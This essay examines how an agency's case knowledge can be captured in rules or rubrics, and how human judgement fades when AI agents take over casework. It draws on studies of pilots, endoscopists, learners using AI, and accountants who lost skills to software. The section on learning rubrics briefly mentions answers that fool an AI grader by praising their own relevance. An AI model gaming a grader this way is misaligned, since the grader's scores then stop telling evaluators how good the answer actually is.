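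A standard can also change without anyone learning anything about the cases. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It covers only models that had not changed. For fourteen pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024, when the data were densest, people's choice of the better answer showed no trend.

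This probably happened because people judge an answer against the answers they are used to, and AI models were improving quickly. Caseworkers' standards could drift in the same way. After a winter of eviction cases, an unpaid heating bill may look minor, although the purpose of the hardship fund has not changed. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift from their data by using votes on other unchanged models as a reference. An agency could do something similar by having people judge a set of old claims again alongside the new ones.

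### Ripple-down rules

In Australia in the late 1980s, Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed a method for collecting criteria case by case. Compton had worked on a program in Sydney that interpreted thyroid blood tests using rules drawn from specialists. When a specialist explained why an interpretation was wrong, the explanation sounded like a general rule, but adding it to the program could make other interpretations wrong. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), Compton and Jansen argued that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on which alternative they are arguing against.

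Their method, called ripple-down rules, would work like this at the hardship agency:

1. The system has a rule that refuses anyone with savings above the limit. It keeps the claim that prompted the rule, from a man with a large sum in his own account.
2. A woman claims whose former partner controls their joint account. The system refuses her, and a caseworker says that it should pay.
3. The system lists the differences between her claim and the man's. Hers involves a joint account, a former partner who controls it, and two children.
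4. The caseworker picks the difference that justifies paying her, which is the former partner's control of the account.
5. The system adds this as an exception to the refusal rule and stores the woman's claim with it.

The system checks the exception only when the original rule would refuse someone. The man's claim is still decided as before, because it lacks the feature the caseworker picked. If the next claimant has a blocked joint account but also large savings of her own, the system will wrongly pay her, and a caseworker can then add an exception to the exception.

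The caseworker never has to state a complete criterion, only what makes one claim different from another. Each correction also applies to a limited range of cases, so an unusual case does less damage. The method should expose some kinds of drift too. If a caseworker wants to pay someone whose claim matches the man's in every respect, there is no difference to pick, so the caseworker has to admit that one of the two decisions is wrong.

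Pathology laboratories have used the method for decades. In the early 1990s a pathologist at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, who was not a programmer, built a system of about 2,000 rules while the laboratory was using it, taking a few minutes to add each one. In *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), Compton and colleagues reported on a laboratory that used a commercial version. Over 29 months its pathologists added more than 16,000 rules while the system interpreted about six million cases, or roughly one new rule for every 375 cases. Some of the rules extended the system to new kinds of test, but others refined existing rules, which fits the suspicion that criteria are never quite final.

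These figures show that experts will keep correcting such a system if it takes little effort, but not that patients did better. The method also depends on someone noticing the mistakes, and the pathologists were already reading the reports as part of their job. If nobody at the hardship agency reads the refusals, nobody will write the exception for blocked accounts. Thousands of nested exceptions are also hard to read as a policy, so the agency might decide claims well without anyone being able to state its rule.

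### When judging cases teaches anything

Ripple-down rules treat the expert's correction as right, but psychologists have good reason to doubt that experience makes judgements right. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all the studies. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, and the clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. The formulas' advantage held whether or not the clinicians were experienced.

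This casts some doubt on the idea that casework teaches people to judge. But somebody has to decide what goes into the formula, and Robyn Dawes, another psychologist in this tradition, argued that experts are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining it. Meehl pointed out that a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week until he breaks his leg. A blocked account is a similar exception to the savings limit, because the owner can't use the money. People notice such exceptions, although clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to see too many of them.

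Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The available signs must be reliably linked to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They contrast anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who often never find out whether a diagnosis was correct. An expert's confidence is a poor guide because people can feel equally sure whether or not these conditions are met.

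A hardship caseworker gets plenty of practice, with 5,000 claims a year, but little feedback. Suppose the caseworkers refuse all 100 blocked-account claims and one in ten of these claimants appeals. That makes ten appeals a year among forty caseworkers, so each caseworker would see one of these refusals appealed about once every four years. The other claimants borrow from a sister, lose the flat or move away, and the agency never hears from them, so those refusals look correct to the caseworker. Caseworkers also get no feedback when they approve a claim based on a false story.

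Lack of feedback damages some parts of case knowledge more than others. Without knowing what happens to claimants later, caseworkers can still learn the case mix from the claims that arrive. They can also see that the savings limit defeats its purpose, because the facts of the woman's claim show that she has no money she can use. But they can't learn to tell genuine claims from false ones without finding out which were which. Even then, bank statements and a phone call may not contain reliable signs of the difference, especially if people who lie learn what caseworkers look for.

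Casework probably teaches people which cases exist and where the rule fits badly, but leaves them overconfident about their ability to judge individual claimants. An agency could help them learn to judge claimants better by contacting some of those they refused a few months later.

### Can a machine extract the criteria from an expert's decisions?

An expert's decisions may reflect criteria that the expert can't state. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a formula applies its criteria the same way every time.

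Language models can now turn decisions into written criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of human judgement such criteria capture. They used 317 million judgements, such as whether an examiner granted a patent or a journal accepted a story. One model learned directly from the texts and verdicts, while another could use only scores on written criteria. In coding, maths, journalism and law, the written criteria typically captured 85 per cent or more of what the first model could predict. In fields such as peer review and creative writing, they captured as little as 61 per cent. The researchers claim only that their written criteria missed the rest, not that it is knowledge people can't put into words.

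Those results are encouraging for an agency whose decisions resemble a patent examiner's. But the criteria came from software that analyzed judged cases to find what separated the winners from the losers, not from people writing them in advance.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning criteria from the comments reviewers leave in the margins of a draft. A model infers a list of criteria, predicts what the reviewer would say about a new passage, and revises the list where the prediction fails. Across nine tasks, the average score for these predictions rose from 2.9 out of 10 without any criteria to 4.9 with the final list. But in seven of the tasks, a language model had written the comments from existing criteria, which the method then had to recover. In the two tasks with real comments, scores rose much less, from 3.0 to 3.4 on research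 proposals and from 8.0 to 8.7 on essays.

Once people have written the initial criteria, a model can add to them without an expert. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used criteria written by people to train a model. During training, a second model compared pairs of answers and added criteria for differences that the list had missed. This improved results by up to 8 per cent over a fixed list. People writing criteria in advance can't foresee every trick, such as an answer that fools the grader by praising its own relevance. The researchers instructed the second model to base each new criterion on one of the answers it was comparing and not on its own knowledge, so the method still needed new cases, even though no expert judged them.

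A machine may be able to find a difference between two cases but not predict whether people would care about it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI models judge texts by the same criteria, then asked one of them to rewrite the criteria they disagreed about most. On news summaries, the models then agreed with one another more often, but their judgments came no closer to those of human experts. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. At the hardship agency, this process could produce a savings rule that every AI agent interprets the same way but that still shuts out people with blocked accounts.

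Researchers who work directly with experts also rely on examples. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes several hundred hours of interviews with people such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The interviewers adapted methods Klein had used, showing the experts AI-generated work and asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds.

For *PRBench* (2025), lawyers and finance professionals wrote detailed criteria for grading answers, and independent experts agreed with 93.9 per cent of them. This is limited evidence that people can write down their criteria before judging cases, because each list covered a single question, which the expert had in view while writing. Writing such a list is closer to deciding one claim than to writing a policy for 200,000 claims.

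Even good written criteria may depend on what the people who wrote them remember. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers drew up criteria with members of the communities concerned, and then a colleague who had not worked with those members tried to apply them. People's own interpretations affected how they applied the criteria. In borderline cases, the researchers who had designed the criteria often relied on their memories of what the community members had decided and why. At the hardship agency, the five former caseworkers can still rely on memory in this way when the policy is unclear, but their successors will have only the text.

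## How quickly does judgement fade without practice?

The five former caseworkers at the hardship agency can fill gaps in the written policy only while they remember their casework. Most of the evidence on how long such knowledge lasts comes from people with very different jobs, including plant operators, pilots and doctors.

### Bainbridge on skill, knowledge and monitoring

When a computer runs an industrial plant, engineers expect the operators to watch the computer and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

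An experienced operator who takes over a process from a computer moves it to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and swings above and below it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, fine timing most of all, so an expert who has been watching the computer for a long time may perform like a beginner again. Operators also take over only when the plant is behaving oddly, which is when they need more skill than usual.

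People need knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that they can retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and gave the example of a subject her readers had passed an exam in at school and ignored since. She also argued that this knowledge develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it.

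An operator also has to know what the plant is doing at the moment. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has had no time to do this.

People monitoring a computer can keep their attention on the display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic difficulty is that the engineers installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She thought the operator could at best judge in a general way whether the computer's decisions were acceptable.

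Policy-setters do much the same. The five at the agency can't recheck 200,000 decisions a year, but they can ask whether the overall results are acceptable. They have one advantage over Bainbridge's operator, because an AI agent's ability to apply the savings limit accurately doesn't enable it to decide what the limit should be.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. She cites experiments on attention and on how operators control a process, but gives no figures for how fast skill or knowledge fades.

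### What a policy-setter has to lose

A policy-setter needs no manual skill and can take weeks over a decision, while a plant operator might have only seconds. Slow recall therefore does much less harm to a policy-setter's work. Someone revising the savings limit can look up a half-remembered rule or call a former colleague.

Policy-setters do need something like the operator's diagnostic knowledge, because they have to recognise when an ordinary-looking refusal is really a blocked account. Caseworkers saw only a few blocked accounts a year. If, as Bainbridge argues, people retain knowledge better when they use it often, caseworkers' knowledge of the cases that show where the rule fails was already weak before the AI agents arrived. But people may remember an unusual case because it was unusual.

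For a policy-setter, the equivalent of the operator's feel for the plant is knowing the current mix of cases. This knowledge takes much longer than half an hour to acquire, and it goes out of date.

### Airline pilots without their computers

The best evidence that different abilities fade differently comes from aviation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft, where an autopilot usually moved the controls and a flight management computer tracked the aircraft's position and the next point on its route.

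The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them said they sometimes practised with all the aids switched off. Without those aids, the pilots left the assigned course on just one of 48 occasions during the arrival. They missed somewhat more speed and altitude targets than with the autopilot on, but the differences in that phase were small enough to be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. None had kept up the older method, which uses radio beacons, and only one of the 16 got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, so Casner and colleagues concluded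 that the pilots remembered the procedures but had failed to keep checking where they were and working out what had to happen next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of failures, then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was. When one heading indicator gave a false reading, only nine of the 16 diagnosed the fault, although there was a correct indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. Six followed the faulty indicator off course. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off.

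About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but they tested the pilots only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. The inattentive pilots may always have been worse navigators.

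If they are right, the agency's policy-setters could preserve some case knowledge by following the AI agents' decisions closely. Casner and colleagues doubt how far people can do this, because it is hard to keep thinking about a system that rarely fails.

Practice did not reliably help either. Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The researchers think the training may cover only a few familiar faults. A policy-setter who rehearsed the same dozen hard cases every year might also struggle with a new one.

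### Doctors who used AI on some days

Colonoscopy is a useful test case because doctors' performance is easy to measure. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

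Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The date of each examination determined whether the system was on, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the system arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

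The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

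But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The same 19 doctors did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first, so they may have been more hurried. The patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, though more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for referral for more than a third of the patients. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, possibly because those centres happened to have had a good few months before the AI system arrived.

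With the AI system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, more than they found without it in the same months but less than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. If so, randomised trials that compare AI-assisted with unassisted colonoscopy may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because some doctors in the unassisted group have been using it on other days. Alternatively, the patients who came after January may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI.

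An agency could mislead itself in a similar way by comparing AI agents with caseworkers who have spent six months mostly approving the agents' decisions. The agents may look better partly because the caseworkers have got worse.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. That seems more likely than doctors with decades of experience forgetting how to recognise an adenoma within three months.

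### Doctors after the AI was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen doctors in Norway who did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it altogether. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory test.

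The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of them did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI and then fell back to 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate in the last phase was about the same as in the first.

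Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. This would fit the idea that doctors who rely on AI pay less attention when working without it, but recover once it is permanently removed.

The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence of no harm than it first appears. The AI did not help the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention, and people who don't rely on a machine are unlikely to lose much skill by using it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement over about two years could have hidden a loss. Some of them did only a few examinations in the last phase. The confidence interval for the experienced group also allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large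 as the one in Poland.

Some doctors may even learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, compared three doctors who had trained with an AI system with three who had trained without one. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did alone after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others, and took about a minute longer per examination.

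The study includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to a type of training. Orzeszko and colleagues note that detection rates among trainees range from 14 to 36 per cent, so a gap of five points between two groups of three could easily be due to differences between individual doctors. Still, the result makes sense in Bainbridge's terms. The trainees did the examinations themselves, and the AI system alerted them during the examination whenever it detected something suspicious, so they had both practice and immediate feedback. Policy-setters at the agency get neither when an AI agent decides a claim and files it.

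Most of this research uses small samples, so its results may not hold more widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not try to cover all of them, but the review's conclusion fits the colonoscopy results well.

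### Trials that take AI help away

Randomised trials avoid many of the problems of the Polish study, because chance decides who gets AI help. In the largest recent one, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Some participants could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

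In the first experiment, which used fractions, people given the assistant for the earlier problems solved 57 per cent of the final ones, against 74 per cent for people who worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. More weak participants may therefore have stayed in that group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before introducing the assistant and used those scores to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to six points, 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 against 89 per cent.

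Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so the gap between the groups must have other causes. Part of it is practice, because the people without the assistant had just solved a dozen problems on their own. Another part is probably effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few instant answers, people come to expect a problem to take seconds, and working it out feels harder than it used to. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

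Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill less well with AI. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group scored about 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The unassisted programmers ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. On average, the assistant did not make people significantly faster.

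The loss may last beyond the day. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of what they had submitted. Immediately afterwards, 24 per cent of the AI users could not recall any part of a line, against 4 per cent of the others. In a later test, the figure rose to 41 per cent for the AI users and did not change for the others. Caseworkers who supervise AI agents would presumably remember fewer claims than those who decide the claims themselves.

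School pupils have shown the same pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the others in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without it.

### How people use the help

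Not every trial found harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), people who studied with AI did better on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares this trial with several others, reports that supervisors watched its 211 participants and that the gain was 0.27 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 marks, that would be nearly three marks.

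The trials may differ because people used the assistants differently. In the study with 211 participants, the gains were mostly among those who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who asked it to produce text lost their advantage once the assistant was taken away. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no assistant.

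Shen and Tamkin found something similar when they watched recordings of their programmers. Four people who let the assistant write all the code scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable people who would have learned more anyway.

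*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website where anyone could practise with AI. Among most users, signs of letting AI replace practice were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of those on the rosters of major competitions that prohibit AI. The study is observational, and its explanation is that these competitions select people who practise with AI rather than letting it practise for them. Knowing they would have to compete without AI may also have given people a reason to keep learning.

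Policy-setters at the hardship agency most resemble the programmers who handed over everything, since they take no part in deciding claims. They could ask an AI agent to explain particular refusals, and the trials give some reason to think they would learn from this. However, people in the trials asked for explanations while solving a problem, whereas policy-setters would be reading about finished decisions.

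These trials mainly concern people learning a skill, so they are more relevant to the policy-setters who will replace the five former caseworkers than to the five themselves. Someone who joins the policy team without ever having decided a claim is like the programmer who never wrote the code.

### People who stopped altogether

Most people in these studies either kept doing the task or had never learned it. Very little research covers people like the agency's policy-setters, who once decided thousands of claims a year and then stopped completely.

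Casner and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971. The researchers trained pilots until they were proficient at flying by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, calculating in their heads, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. The researchers concluded that pilots need to practise thinking skills regularly, however well they first learned them.

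Aviation rules reflect this difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly solo when they can navigate by sight, but after six months they may no longer fly by instruments alone.

*Is AI ruining our skills?*, a June 2026 article in Scientific American, mentions a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher. The accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is probably the nearest parallel to the agency, because it concerns office work and a machine that had fully taken over part of it. But the study covers only one point in time, so the accountants could have forgotten those tasks in the first year or the tenth.

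Within four months, pilots in the 1971 study lost some of their ability to recognise an abnormal situation, which is the flying skill most like spotting a hard case. This may not apply to the agency's policy-setters, who had years of casework behind them, whereas the pilots had only just finished training. Policy-setters can also reread a file, while a pilot has to notice the problem at once.

### Judging claims and writing rules

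All this research measures how well people do a task, by counting adenomas found, problems solved or altitude errors. None of the studies asked people to write rules for others to follow, and that ability may fade at a different rate. A former caseworker who now takes twice as long to judge a blocked-account claim may still know that the savings limit needs an exception for such claims. Another may judge claims as well as ever but write rules for the kinds of claim that used to arrive.

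Some of the judgement that fades may have little value. The former caseworkers got so little feedback that they were probably never good at telling genuine claimants from false ones. If five years away from casework makes them worse at this, the agency loses little, and it may gain if they also become less confident.

Policy-setters could also write down some of their knowledge before they stop deciding cases. One page would be enough to record that blocked accounts exist, how often they come up and why the limit is wrong for them. But people can write down only what they expect to need. Suppose a new kind of savings account allows early withdrawal for a large penalty. To decide whether these savings should count, the policy-setters will want to know how caseworkers treated older accounts with similar penalties. Nobody wrote that down, so they have to remember it.

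Researchers could test how quickly people lose the ability to write good rules after leaving casework. They could ask people who left at different times, from last month to ten years ago, to revise the same flawed rule. They could then apply each revised rule to the same set of recent claims, for which a panel had already agreed on the right results, and count the errors.

Even that experiment would miss part of the problem unless it used recent claims, because the case mix changes whether or not anyone forgets. If one claim in twenty were replaced each year by a new kind, then after five years nearly a quarter of the claims reaching the agency would be of kinds that none of its five policy-setters had ever decided, even if they remembered all their old cases.

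## Why can an organisation lose case knowledge without noticing?

If the hardship agency noticed that its policy-setters were losing touch with the claims, it could put people back on casework, but organisations don't always notice. The accountants in the Scientific American article worked for a Finnish company, where nobody realised how much they had forgotten until the company withdrew their software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account after more interviews.

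### The accountants and their software

When a company buys a building or a machine, its accountants spread the cost over the years of use, which they call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax. If nobody tracks the difference and adjusts for it, it grows every year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

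The company, which the researchers call AccComp, did this work for other businesses. In 2008 it started using specialised software. The accountants entered the price of each asset and a method of depreciation, and the software calculated everything else and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The developer updated the software whenever tax law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant pasted them into her replies.

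In 2015 AccComp's managers withdrew the software, although it was working well, because they wanted to run everything on one accounting system. The new system had no function for fixed assets. The accountants had asked for features they would need, but they couldn't give a full list because they didn't know everything the old software did. The company left out a function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax reports, which people had described as a luxury.

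Nobody did the allocation by hand either, because nobody knew it was necessary. Eventually clients and the tax office asked why the balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. According to the 2018 paper, two years of allocations were missing. Consultants from the software's developer had to trace the differences and correct the tax reports. AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but that accountant disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards.

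The accountants rebuilt their skills by working backwards from the old software's records and spreadsheets to learn how it had reached its figures. They also studied its manual and the tax law. The company ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

The two papers almost certainly describe the same company, so they count as one piece of evidence. They use the same pseudonym for it and for its new accounting system, date the change to 2015, and list follow-up interviews of 55, 51 and 48 minutes with people in matching jobs. But the earlier paper describes an IT firm that had used the software for over a decade, while the later one describes an accounting firm that had used it for seven years. Seven years is probably right, because the later paper draws on more interviews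 and gives the date the software arrived, so the loss may have taken less time than the earlier paper implies.

### How the skill wore away

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of causes that feed back on one another. It starts with the burden of the work. Accountants can lighten this burden slowly, by working attentively and becoming more skilled, or immediately, by handing the work to software.

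Relying on software has a side effect, which the researchers describe as a loop:

1. The accountants rely on the software, and nothing goes wrong.
2. They become complacent, and stop worrying about whether they understand the work.
3. They pay less attention to it.
4. Their skill declines, both because they forget things and because they don't learn about changes in the law.
5. The work becomes harder for them to do by hand, so they have more reason to rely on the software.

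The attention in the third step has three parts. Activity awareness means knowing what the software is doing. The accountants could press a key to see how it had reached a figure, but rarely did. Competence maintenance means keeping up with the law. One accountant often stopped listening in training sessions because the developer would build any changes in the law into the software. Output assessment means checking the result. The accountants were legally responsible for the tax reports but sent them off without examining them.

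A second loop involved the company's managers. The software saved time, so the accountants could do other work and the company performed better. The managers therefore saw no reason to insist on training. They required only one accountant to attend outside courses and never tested the others, who paid even less attention as a result.

The fifth step in the first loop needs some care, because the accountants couldn't feel that the work had become harder while the software was doing it for them. They would have found out only by trying it themselves. So the loop explains why they would struggle without the software better than it explains why they relied on it more each year.

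The developer meant the software's explanations to help accountants understand the work, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations also reassured people that they could look things up if they needed to. AI agents that write down a reason for every decision could have the same effect on policy-setters, who may feel they know why claims fail because the reasons are in the log.

### Why nobody saw it

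The accountants judged their own work by the reports, which were correct. Before 2008 the tax office had often asked about errors or unclear entries, and an accountant had to understand the figures to reply. The software removed most of the errors and supplied the replies, so the accountants no longer had occasion to discover what they had forgotten.

The managers also looked at results, which had improved. The team leader said afterwards, "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use" (FAMSyst is the researchers' name for the software). The head of the unit, who knew the work well, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the software's report.

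AccComp eventually found out about its loss of skill because clients and the tax office check whether figures match. The hardship agency might never get such a warning. When its AI agents refuse 100 people with blocked accounts, every refusal follows the policy and there are no mismatched figures. The agency also needs its case knowledge whenever it revises the policy, whereas AccComp's accountants needed their skill only when the software was gone. Until then, the developer kept up with the law and improved the software as new customers brought new kinds of cases. At the agency, the policy-setters would have to do that work while losing the knowledge it requires.

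### What one company can establish

A single case shows that an organisation can lose an ability for years while its results improve and its staff and managers suspect nothing, but not how often this happens. The researchers found the loss by accident while interviewing people about automation in general, because the company had just withdrawn the software. A similar firm that kept its software would look fine from outside whether or not its accountants had forgotten anything.

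Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody had measured their skill before the software arrived or while they used it. They described the change from memory when they wanted the software's functions back, so they had some reason to stress how much they had depended on it. To avoid leading them, the researchers didn't mention skill erosion until the interviewees did. The researchers also discussed their diagram with four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem. But those four had already read a summary of the diagram, so their agreement is weak support.

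Forgetting is also only part of the explanation, because one of the accountants had never managed fixed assets without the software and so had no manual skill to lose. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested comparing firms that had used the same software, some of which had since given it up. This would help distinguish forgetting from never having learned, especially if the researchers tested the staff.

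### Losing the human decisions

AccComp's accountants could at least compare their own calculations with the old software's records. To check its AI agents, an agency needs human decisions to compare with theirs. It has plenty at the handover, just as Meta had its experienced reviewers' decisions when it tested its models, but it gets no new ones afterwards.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that researchers can run an AI system on old cases to see what it would have decided, but can't do the same with people. The agency can therefore test its AI agents on a claim from five years ago, but it can't find out how its caseworkers, who have moved to other jobs, would have decided a claim from last week.

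A more basic problem is that an organisation's decisions affect which outcomes it can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether defendants come back for their hearings only if the judge releases them, and the released defendants aren't a random sample. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for families that officials decided to investigate.

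Suppose everyone who receives a payment from the hardship agency must send in receipts and bank statements three months later, and these show whether the claim was genuine. If it pays 120,000 claims and refuses 80,000, it can count the false claims among the 120,000. The people it refused send nothing, so it can't count the genuine claims among the 80,000.

Now suppose the policy-setters consider a new savings rule that would pay 4,000 of the refused claims and leave every other decision as it is. The new rule would lead to 4,000 fewer mistakes than the old one if all those claims are genuine, and 4,000 more if all are false. The organisation can't use its records to narrow this range of 8,000 mistakes, which is 4 per cent of all claims.

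D'Amour gives a general formula for the width of the range, based on work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues:

(1 + c) × the share of cases that the current system refuses and the new one would accept

Here c is the harm of wrongly refusing someone divided by the harm of wrongly paying someone. In the example c is 1 and the share is 2 per cent, which gives a range of 4 per cent. If wrongly refusing someone is three times as bad as wrongly paying someone, c is 3 and the range doubles to 8 per cent. The more the agency cares about wrongful refusals, the less it can learn from its records about whether to relax the rule.

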